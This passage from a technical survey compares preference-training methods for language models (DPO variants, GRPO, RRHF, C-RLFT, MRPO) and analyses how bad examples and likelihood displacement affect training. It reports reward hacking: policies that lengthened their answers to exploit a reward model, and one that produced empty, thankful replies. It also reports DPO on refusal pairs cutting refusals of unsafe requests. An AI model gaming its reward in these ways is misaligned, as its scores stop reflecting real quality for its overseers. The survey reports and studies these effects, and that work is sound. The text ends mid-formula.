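PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both their loss and their sampling. Online DPO separates the effects of these differences by keeping DPO's loss but training on fresh samples. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and a good answer and a bad one form a preference pair. After one DPO update, the new policy generates the next answers.

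Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared this with ordinary DPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a newer variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward, so it needs no critic. If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

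Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and for general instructions, a reward model scored the responses. The offline runs used answers from the starting model and the same kind of judge, so the main difference between offline and online DPO was whether the answers came from an up-to-date model. Every ten training steps, the "semi-online" runs below updated the model that wrote the answers.

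| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The first two columns show the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The others show results on instruction-following tests, judged by GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. On Math500, online DPO scored 5.0 points higher than offline DPO and 0.6 points higher than GRPO. On instruction-following, online DPO and GRPO each scored highest on one test, and both scored far higher than offline DPO.

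The answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. On Math500, updating the model that writes the answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating it every step. Less frequent updates are more efficient because many machines can write answers in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one in DPO, but this did no better than using one random pair per prompt.

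Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs may exaggerate the benefit of fresh samples. They used only 1,000 prompts, so offline DPO trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 pairs, while the online methods trained on new answers in every pass. The reward model also gave longer answers higher scores, and the online policies learned to write longer ones. The researchers allowed for length when they chose which version of each model to test, but they could not rule out some exploitation of the reward model.

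Earlier studies found a larger remaining difference between the losses. *Humanline* (2025) cites work in which online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap with PPO. It also cites the reverse experiment, in which PPO trained on a fixed dataset performed about as well as offline DPO. Most of PPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on fresh samples.

Xu and colleagues' programming results fit this pattern less well, because iterative DPO remained worse than SFT even with nearly perfect labels. Some differences in their procedure might matter. They collected new answers only between rounds, and when none of the policy's five programs was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts.

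### Newer comparisons with GRPO

Most recent comparisons use GRPO in place of PPO. The two can perform similarly. *AgentArk* (2026) compared them using the same fixed reward models and found their scores within 0.7 percentage points of each other in every test.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with a shared codebase. At 1.5 billion parameters, the starting model solved 31.2% of the test problems. DPO raised this to 49.1%, SFT on the dataset's own solutions to 54.4%, and a version of GRPO to 58.0%. But on MATH, a harder set of problems that the models hadn't trained on, DPO and GRPO scored about the same, at 26.5% and 26.6%. Li suggests that the gains on GSM8K came largely from learning to present answers in the required format.

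Two other versions of GRPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, so the choice of GRPO version mattered more than the choice between DPO and the best version. The ranking also depended on model size. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%. At 7 billion, DPO beat SFT by more than seven points, but Li ran no reinforcement learning at that size. At 1.5 billion, none of 19 alternatives to the DPO loss beat the original by a statistically significant margin.

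DPO's disadvantage may shrink in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026) compares DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for training models that judge computer programs. At 1.5 billion parameters, offline DPO did worse than random guessing and trailed GRPO by 23.3 points on a test of picking the best program. At 14 billion, the gap was 6.7 points.

In both studies, GRPO trained on fresh answers and DPO on a fixed dataset. The studies show what a developer might gain by switching from one complete method to the other, but they can't show whether any gain comes from the loss or the sampling.

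DPO can do better when the policy rarely gives a good answer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes experiments on training models to follow information in the prompt even when it contradicts what they learned earlier. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, GRPO produced small gains, SFT moderate ones and DPO the largest. DPO's best score, close to the maximum, was on questions like those in its training data.

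The paper's conclusion covers only starting models that rarely gave the answer in the prompt, which are difficult to train with GRPO. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers. In about 92% of groups, all eight will be wrong, so every advantage will be zero and the policy will learn nothing from the reward. DPO can use a good answer from a person or another model.

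DPO also did better than GRPO in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used both methods to fine-tune a language model that writes plans. Plans from the DPO model led to success on 21% of tasks, compared with 18% for GRPO. The DPO model left slightly fewer instructions unsolved, 166 compared with 175.

### Results from complete systems

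Developers of working models sometimes find that reinforcement learning isn't worth the effort. In *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025) tried PPO, DPO and three other preference methods on a Polish language model. They built a Polish reward model for PPO, but PPO did not improve on DPO. They chose DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that adds a penalty if the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The report gives no scores for the PPO run and doesn't describe its tuning. Given Xu and colleagues' experience with PPO on APPS, one unsuccessful run is weak evidence about the algorithm.

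*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports a similar experience with GRPO when training a statistics model. It found that GRPO was very sensitive to its settings and to the mixture of training problems, and often improved one skill while worsening another, whereas DPO gave steadier results. But the GRPO runs used a mixture of statistics and mathematics problems, while DPO used preference pairs, so the data differed as well as the algorithm.

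*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for offline training. It describes a research agent, a model that answers difficult questions through many rounds of web searches. The team trained Qwen3 8B with SFT on 33,000 records of successful searches, then had it attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the team paired the best two with the worst two to make about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

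DPO raised the SFT model's scores on all six benchmarks, by between 1.0 and 3.9 points. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of finding obscure information on the Chinese web, OffSeeker scored 26.6%, slightly above the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size trained with online reinforcement learning. WebExplorer-8B, another agent trained with reinforcement learning, scored 31.8%. Across the six benchmarks, WebExplorer-8B beat OffSeeker on three and lost on three.

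These agents learned from different questions and examples, so we can't tell from their scores which algorithm is better. Reinforcement learning also helped some rival agents much more than others. It raised one version of WebSailor from 28.3% to 44.1% on BrowseComp-ZH, but after it DeepDive-9B scored 15.1%, slightly less than it did after SFT.

OffSeeker has a clearer advantage in cost. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on web searches to train an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 steps. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. They list the search cost of offline training as zero, but this excludes the searches needed to create the training examples. Other developers can now reuse those examples.

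## How do methods built for many sources work?

DPO can learn from answers from any source, but it needs them in pairs and doesn't use information about who wrote them. From 2023 onwards, researchers designed methods for mixed sources. RRHF ranks any number of answers to the same prompt, while C-RLFT needs only one answer per prompt and labels it with its source. Two later methods keep DPO's loss, but one adds reference models and the other varies how the pairs are built. RRHF and C-RLFT are now mostly of historical interest, because they were tested on models several generations old and newer multi-source methods usually build on DPO.

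### RRHF: ranking answers from any writer

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues published *RRHF* (2023) a month before DPO appeared. They wanted a simpler alternative to PPO that could also learn from answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 or human experts.

The developer collects several answers to each prompt, and a person or a reward model ranks them. The policy then gives each answer a score of its own, which is the answer's average log-probability per token:

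pᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x) / |yᵢ|

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. Without dividing by |yᵢ|, long answers would score badly just for being long. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −13.9 and one of 200 tokens has −138.6, but both score −0.69 after the division.

The ranking loss adds up the cases in which the policy scores a worse answer above a better one:

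ranking loss = Σ max(0, p_worse − p_better)

The sum covers every pair of answers to the prompt. Suppose the best answer has a score of −1.2, the middle one −0.9 and the worst −1.5. The policy wrongly scores the middle answer 0.3 above the best. The other two pairs are in the right order, so they contribute zero, and the loss is 0.3. Training on this loss raises the best answer's score and lowers the middle one's. It leaves the worst answer alone, because the policy already ranks it last. Once the best answer's score exceeds the middle one's by any amount, the ranking loss is zero.

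A policy could satisfy the ranking loss while giving all three answers very low probabilities. RRHF therefore adds the ordinary SFT loss on the best answer, with equal weight. Yuan and colleagues found that giving the ranking loss 10 or 100 times more weight made the results worse.

RRHF has no reference model. Yuan and colleagues argue that the method doesn't need a KL penalty because the answers are fixed before training starts. If the developer also ranks the answers in advance, only one model has to be in memory.

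### How well RRHF worked

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on HH-RLHF, mainly with Alpaca, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they used four answers from the model and the two in the dataset. An existing reward model ranked all six and also graded the results.

RRHF roughly matched PPO in a test on Alpaca, whose mean reward was −1.18 before training and −1.03 after PPO. RRHF's result depended on how Alpaca produced its four answers. The mean reward was −1.03 with diverse beam search, which looks for several likely answers that differ from one another, and −0.96 with random sampling, which PPO also used. In 100 comparisons by human judges, the beam-search version of RRHF won 27 against PPO, tied 48 and lost 25, though two judges gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of pairs.

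The ranking loss helped modestly. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and kept only supervised fine-tuning on the best answer, the mean reward with ordinary beam search fell from −1.03 to −1.14.

They also varied the sources of the answers:

| Answers used to train Alpaca | Average reward of the best answer to each prompt | Mean reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two from HH-RLHF | −1.28 | −1.31 |
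| Four from Alpaca | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| All six | −0.95 | −1.02 |

Training on the dataset's answers alone made Alpaca worse. Adding them to Alpaca's own answers helped by only 0.06, though three runs with all six answers differed by up to 0.04. In every row, the trained model's reward is close to that of the best answers it saw. On this evidence, a new source helps RRHF when it sometimes supplies the best answer to a prompt. The experiment can't separate the effects of more sources and more answers, and it included no human writers. Yuan and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as human-written, but Anthropic's models wrote them.

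Leaving out the reference model caused a problem when the policy generated new answers during training. The mean reward rose to 0.34, far above any other result, but the policy had learned to produce friendly, meaningless replies full of thanks. With a KL penalty, the mean reward was a more believable −0.86.

Yuan and colleagues used a wider mix of sources to train **Wombat**, a general chat model that started from Alpaca. Each prompt had five answers: two from ChatGPT and one each from LLaMA, Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. ChatGPT scored them for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, which produced usable scores for 46,000 of the 52,000 prompts. On an 80-question test, Wombat beat Alpaca by 616 points to 567. It also beat a version of Alpaca trained with SFT on ChatGPT's answers, by 612 to 574, but lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669.

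The comparison with the ChatGPT-trained Alpaca suggests that Wombat learned something from the ranked answers that it would not have learned by imitating ChatGPT. But ChatGPT judged Wombat's training answers and wrote some of them, and Wombat also had more answers to learn from than Alpaca did.

### RRHF compared with DPO

Direct comparisons mostly favour DPO. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model that they had not used in training. DPO scored 0.611, the SFT model 0.532 and RRHF 0.523. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, DPO won 55% and lost 24%, while RRHF won 28% and lost 39%.

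*SimPO* (2024) compares the two methods in four settings, after tuning each method. Two settings use pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from a pool of 17 models. In the other two, the model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The table shows win rates in per cent, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model | Writers | AlpacaEval 2: RRHF | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | Arena-Hard: RRHF | Arena-Hard: DPO |
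|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | Pool | 11.6 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | Pool | 12.1 | 18.2 | 6.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | The model itself | 25.3 | 26.8 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The model itself | 31.3 | 40.3 | 26.5 | 32.6 |

DPO outperformed RRHF in seven of the eight comparisons, both with answers from a pool and with the model's own answers. However, RRHF had only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so these results don't test its ability to rank a longer list.

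The method in *SimPO* uses the same length-normalised score as RRHF and also has no reference model, but it replaces the ranking loss with a smooth one like DPO's and drops the SFT term. In the two Mistral settings, these changes raised the AlpacaEval score from RRHF's 11.6 and 25.3 to 16.8 and 30.9. Requiring the chosen response to win by a set margin raised it further, to 21.5 and 32.1, well above DPO. The length-normalised score is therefore probably not why RRHF does worse. More likely causes are the SFT term and the ranking loss, which falls to zero once the responses are in the right order.

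### C-RLFT: labelling each answer with its source

RRHF needs several answers to the same prompt, but many collections of conversations have only one per prompt. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The conversations had no preference labels, so the researchers treated the name of the model as a rough sign of an answer's quality.

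C-RLFT, short for conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning, involves no reinforcement learning in practice. Every turn in a training conversation carries a label naming GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the source, and the model learns to write answers that match each label. When the model is in use, the program always supplies the GPT-4 label. The method is a form of conditional SFT in which the label gives the source of each answer rather than a judgement on it.

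C-RLFT also gives the better source more weight. The derivation starts from a reward r_c that depends only on the source c: 1 for GPT-4 and some lower number α for GPT-3.5. The policy should maximise

average of r_c − β · KL(π ‖ π_c)

This is the RLHF objective with a different reference. In place of the starting model, π_c is the distribution of answers that the source itself gives. Wang, Cheng and colleagues reasoned that even GPT-3.5 wrote better answers than an open model that had not yet been through SFT. The optimum has the same form as in RLHF:

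π*(y | x, c) = π_c(y | x, c) · exp(r_c / β) / Z(x, c)

The remaining step is to train the policy to match π*. Minimising the divergence KL(π* ‖ πθ) means giving high probability to answers drawn from π*. The dataset's answers come from π_c instead, but multiplying each one's contribution by exp(r_c / β) corrects for the difference. The result is an SFT loss with weights:

loss = − Σ exp(r_c / β) · log πθ(y | x, c)

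Only the ratio between the two weights affects the balance between the sources, so the researchers set them to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

The reward has no effect on the ideal policy, though the derivation suggests it does. All answers from one source have the same reward, so exp(r_c / β) appears in every term of Z and cancels, leaving π* equal to π_c. The ideal policy therefore copies GPT-4 exactly under one label and GPT-3.5 under the other. The weights can still matter in practice, because one network with limited capacity has to learn both. About 6,000 conversations with a weight of 1 count for roughly as much as 64,000 with a weight of 0.1, so the weighting gives the two sources nearly equal influence.

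### Labels matter more than weights

The resulting model, openchat-13b, started from Llama 2 13B. Three instruction-following tests compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 in one test and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the other two. Its average win rate was 77.3%, the highest of the open 13-billion-parameter models in the comparison. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF on about 2.9 million preferences, averaged 74.4%.

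Wang, Cheng and colleagues then removed the labels and the weights separately:

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights (C-RLFT) | 77.3% |
| Labels only | 74.0% |
| Weights only | 60.5% |
| Neither (SFT on everything) | 52.7% |
| SFT on GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |

Labels alone added 21.3 points to plain SFT, and weights alone added 7.8. On top of the labels, the weights added only 3.3. This fits the derivation, in which the labels, but not the weights, determine the ideal policy.

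The GPT-3.5 answers helped only when they were labelled. Mixing them with GPT-4's answers without labels lowered the score from 64.5% to 52.7%, while mixing them with labels raised it to 74.0%. The model apparently learned general skills from the weaker answers without copying their lower quality. The finished model performed substantially worse when it was given the GPT-3.5 label instead of the GPT-4 label, so it had learned to distinguish the two kinds of answer.

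Giving the source label only at the start of a conversation worked much worse than repeating it at every turn, possibly because an early instruction affects the model less as the conversation grows.

C-RLFT treats all answers from a source alike, which is a weakness. A poor GPT-4 answer gets the good label and full weight, while an excellent GPT-3.5 answer gets neither. GPT-4 was also a judge in the evaluation, which could favour a model trained to write like GPT-4. However, openchat-13b still led the open 13-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval when GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 was the judge.

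Wang, Cheng and colleagues did not compare C-RLFT with DPO, which would have needed a second answer to each prompt. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) reports that a related method, also a reward-weighted form of SFT, achieved higher average rewards than DPO on HH-RLHF's test sets. That supports weighted SFT in general, but not the use of a source's name as the reward.

### MRPO: several reference models

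In *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2025) wanted a policy to learn from several existing models, instead of comparing it only with its own starting point. In their method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), the additional models supply probabilities for answers that are already in the dataset. They don't write any answers, so MRPO is not multi-source training in the usual sense.

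They replaced the single KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a weighted sum of penalties, one for each reference model. They could not solve this objective exactly, so they solved a simpler one that is never higher than the original. Its solution leads to the ordinary DPO loss with a "virtual" reference model:

π̃_ref(y | x) = 1 / Σₖ [αₖ / πₖ(y | x)]

The virtual reference's probability for an answer is a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, with weights αₖ that add up to 1. This mean stays close to the lowest probability. If two models with equal weights give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the virtual reference gives it about 0.02.

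Aminian, Asadi and colleagues later found the exact solution in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025). It uses a weighted geometric mean, which would be 0.07 in this example before rescaling. The rescaling factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in DPO, just as Z does. The margin for a pair is therefore the weighted average of the margins DPO would calculate with each reference model separately.

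Models from different families can assign log-probabilities hundreds of units apart to the same long answer. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far each additional model's log-probability can be from that of the policy's starting model. If the starting model's log-probability is −200, a 10% limit keeps the others between −220 and −180. On one small dataset, DPO ranked 54% of new pairs correctly, while MRPO ranked 61% correctly with this limit and 45% without it.

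The method also gives more weight to a reference model whose scores for the two answers in a pair are further apart. This gap measures the model's confidence but not its accuracy, so a model that scores the wrong answer much higher also gets a high weight.

Le and colleagues report that MRPO consistently outperforms DPO. When they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on UltraFeedback with a Mistral model as the second reference, accuracy on new preference pairs was 72.9%, compared with 69.8% for DPO. With the two models' roles reversed, it was 73.2%, compared with 72.0% for DPO. GPT-4o compared answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts and rated MRPO's better in 45.0% of cases and DPO's better in 31.3%. With three reference models, MRPO's average over six general benchmarks was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than DPO's.

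A later test was much less favourable. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, using seven reference models of up to 14 billion parameters. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO did better than every multi-reference method, including four new ways of setting the weights, when it used any one of six of the seven reference models. On UltraFeedback, one of the four new methods had a slightly higher average than DPO, but the difference was within the range of error. The original MRPO broke down numerically within five training steps on UltraFeedback, possibly because the answers in that dataset were longer.

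Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference model mainly keeps the policy's language coherent, while almost all the useful information comes from the preference pairs. They trained one small policy on only 5,000 pairs and didn't evaluate written answers, so their test doesn't rule out benefits for larger models. *InfiFPO* (2025), which also replaces DPO's reference with a combination of several models, reports raising the average score of Microsoft's Phi-4 on 11 benchmarks from 79.95 to 83.33. That gain is over the starting model, so it includes whatever ordinary preference training would have added.

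### Mixing kinds of feedback

*Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) varied the feedback according to how hard a prompt was for the model. The idea comes from educational psychology, which distinguishes what students can do alone, what they can do with help and what they can't yet do even with help.

Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, first answered 30,000 prompts that covered question answering, conversation and summarising Reddit posts. The researchers divided the prompts into three equal groups by how uncertain the model was about its answer. GPT-3.5 provided the feedback.

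- **Easy prompts:** GPT-3.5 suggested improvements, and Vicuna-7B rewrote its own answer. The rewrite became the chosen response and the original the rejected one.
- **Medium prompts:** GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer itself, and its version became the chosen response.
- **Hard prompts:** The larger Vicuna-13B wrote a second answer, and GPT-3.5 picked the better of the two.

All the feedback ends up as preference pairs, so this is a way of building a dataset and not a rival to DPO. Yu and colleagues used the pairs for both DPO and RLHF. For comparison, they also trained models with only one kind of feedback on all the prompts. A separate reward model gave the DPO versions these scores:

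| Training | Summaries | Questions | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B before training | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.488 | 0.609 |
| DPO, suggestions only | 0.349 | 1.235 | 1.105 | 0.896 |
| DPO, GPT-3.5 rewrites only | 0.462 | 1.276 | 1.008 | 0.915 |
| DPO, choices between two answers only | 0.457 | 1.179 | 1.054 | 0.897 |
| DPO, mixed by difficulty | 1.523 | 1.437 | 1.207 | 1.389 |

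The mixture scored highest on every task, but most of its lead came from summaries, where each single kind of feedback had made the model worse. Human judges also preferred the mixture, choosing it over GPT-3.5 rewrites alone in 49.5% of comparisons and choosing the rewrites in 14.5%. The gap was 73 points on summaries and about 16 on the other tasks.

Yu and colleagues also report scores from GPT-4, but the row for DPO with rewrites is identical to the one for RLHF with rewrites, which is probably a copying error. A more serious problem is that their main comparisons don't include a mixture of feedback assigned at random, so the results suggest that combining kinds of feedback helps, but not that matching them to difficulty helps. Each kind of feedback also comes from a different writer, so the variety of writers could account for some of the gain.

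### What the methods do with a bad answer

| Method | What it needs for each prompt | What it does with a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | One better and one worse answer | Pushes it down relative to the reference model, less strongly as the margin grows |
| RRHF | Two or more ranked answers | Pushes it down only while the policy scores it above a better answer |
| C-RLFT | One answer and the name of its source | Imitates it under its source's label |
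| MRPO | A preference pair, plus its probabilities under several models | Pushes it down as in DPO, relative to the combined reference |
| Diverse feedback | The model's answer, plus a suggestion, a rewrite or a second answer | Makes it the rejected response in a pair for DPO or RLHF |

C-RLFT is the exception because its loss has no term designed to lower an answer's probability. This makes it stable and lets it learn from weak answers, but the finished model can still produce them if someone supplies the wrong label. That may be acceptable when the worse source is merely less capable, but it is more concerning if that source's answers are dangerous.

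RRHF and DPO don't preserve bad answers in this way, but they need data showing which of several answers to the same prompt is better. If a developer has a large archive with one answer per prompt, C-RLFT takes much less work, because RRHF and DPO would require someone to generate and judge new answers to every prompt.

### Later methods

More recent work on many sources often keeps the DPO loss unchanged and focuses on how to assemble the data. *FuseRL* (2025) uses several models' answers to each prompt in two stages, first for SFT on the good answers and then for preference training. It reports that using all the models' answers reduces the bias from relying on one. It also describes an earlier method, WRPO, which starts with answers from the model being trained and gradually shifts towards good answers from other models.

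*FuseChat-3.0* (2025) also collects answers from several models and runs SFT before DPO, but it builds each preference pair from a single model's answers, with the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The policy therefore can't lower the loss just by learning to tell one model's style from another's, as it can with strong-over-weak pairs. Different pairs come from different models, so the policy still trains on a range of good answers.

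## What does a bad example teach a model, and when does it do harm?

A bad example teaches a model to give one answer less often, but it doesn't show what to answer instead. Most of the lost probability goes to other answers that were already likely. Bad examples therefore help most when those answers are good, and in several experiments they led to improvements that good examples alone did not. They can do harm if the most likely alternative is worse, if training lowers the bad answer's probability too far, or if the chosen response in a preference pair loses probability along with the rejected one.

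### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.2, a bad answer with probability 0.1, and other answers with a combined probability of 0.7. Training halves the bad answer's probability, which frees 0.05. If the remaining answers share this in proportion to their current probabilities, the good answer gains about 0.011 and the others gain about 0.039. Even removing the bad answer completely would raise the good one only to about 0.222. Training on a good example is more direct, because SFT can raise the good answer's probability to 0.4 or 0.9 whatever the model preferred before.

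When training penalises a token, tokens that are already likely gain more than a proportional share of the probability it loses. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that the penalised token's logit falls, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Raising a logit multiplies the token's probability, and the larger rise for likely tokens multiplies theirs by a larger factor.

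The table applies this rule to the example, treating each whole answer as one token. In the last two rows, a single large training step halves the bad answer's probability.

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Others in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Proportional sharing | 0.211 | 0.050 | 0.739 |
| Training step, others are seven answers at 0.1 each | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.727 |
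| Training step, others are one answer at 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.050 | 0.777 |

In the third row, the good answer is the most likely alternative, so it gains more than its share of the probability the bad answer loses. In the last row, the good answer becomes less likely, though it wasn't penalised, because one dominant answer gains more probability than the bad answer loses. If that dominant answer is also wrong, training on the bad example has made the model worse.

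### When does the pushing stop?

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted text. The crudest version, the reversed SFT loss, has no natural stopping point. Its push on an unwanted token's logit has strength 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely.

Other losses shrink towards zero as p, the model's probability of producing the bad example, falls. Unlikelihood training takes its name from a 2019 method for preventing repetitive and dull text, mentioned in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025). That method uses the loss −log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of zero when p is zero. In their analysis, Zhu and colleagues use a third kind of penalty, common in reinforcement learning, that applies to p itself.

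| Token's probability | Push from reversed SFT loss | Push from −log(1 − p) | Push from a penalty on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The reversed SFT loss still pushes a token's probability down at almost full strength when that probability is already as low as 0.001. All tokens share the same network, so this unnecessary push can make the model's output worse on unrelated text.

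DPO also works with log-probabilities, but its weight on each pair shrinks as the margin grows, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. If beta is 0.1 and the chosen response's probability stays the same, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the rejected response is 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The weight doesn't fall below 0.01 until the rejected response is about 10²⁰ times less likely, so the push against it fades only after it has practically disappeared.

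The same fading is possible without a chosen response. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes a loss called NPO, which is like DPO with the chosen half removed:

loss = − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log [πθ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

NPO begins with the same push as the reversed SFT loss and weakens as the policy's probability for the bad answer falls below the reference model's. It still doesn't show the model which answer should replace the bad one.

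### Likelihood displacement

DPO's weight doesn't stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

Because DPO compares the logarithms of probabilities, it is easier to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by lowering the rejected one's probability than by raising the chosen one's. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 0.9 widens the gap between the log-probabilities by about 0.81. Lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.044 widens it by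 about the same amount, and lowering it to 0.0001 widens it by about 6.9.

To find out where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They ran SFT on the preferred words, then DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in probability during each run, averaged across runs.

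| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None; other forms of "yes" gained |

In the first three rows, the chosen and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, but some of the probability moved to words that mean something else. For example, a model that learned to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". The change in the last row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement.

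The cause is how models represent words. A model stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and the token's logit depends on how well this vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", the subtraction cancels much of the negative meaning they share.

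A made-up example shows the effect. Each word has two numbers, the first for negative meaning and the second for being a plain reply. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), so "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in this direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" rises relative to "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

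CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²

Here h_w is the sum of the model's internal states over the chosen response, and h_l is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher CHES score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each with a different level of CHES. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

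### When a model learns to refuse less

Razin and colleagues also showed that displacement can undo safety training. They took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe requests, and had each write two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model ranked refusals above other answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have made refusals more common, but on the training prompts it cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on.

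In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO was penalising one refusal to promote another. This is the "No" and "Never" problem on a larger scale. Training separately on pairs of two non-refusals also reduced the refusal rate.

The damage isn't inevitable. When Razin and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't drop. They also suggest that displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. Refusals are different because many of the alternatives are dangerous.

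### DPO-Positive and other remedies

DPO-Positive, which Ociepa and colleagues used for their Polish model, Bielik, penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. If ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, their version of the loss is

loss = − log σ( β · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l) − λ · max(0, −ℓ_w) )

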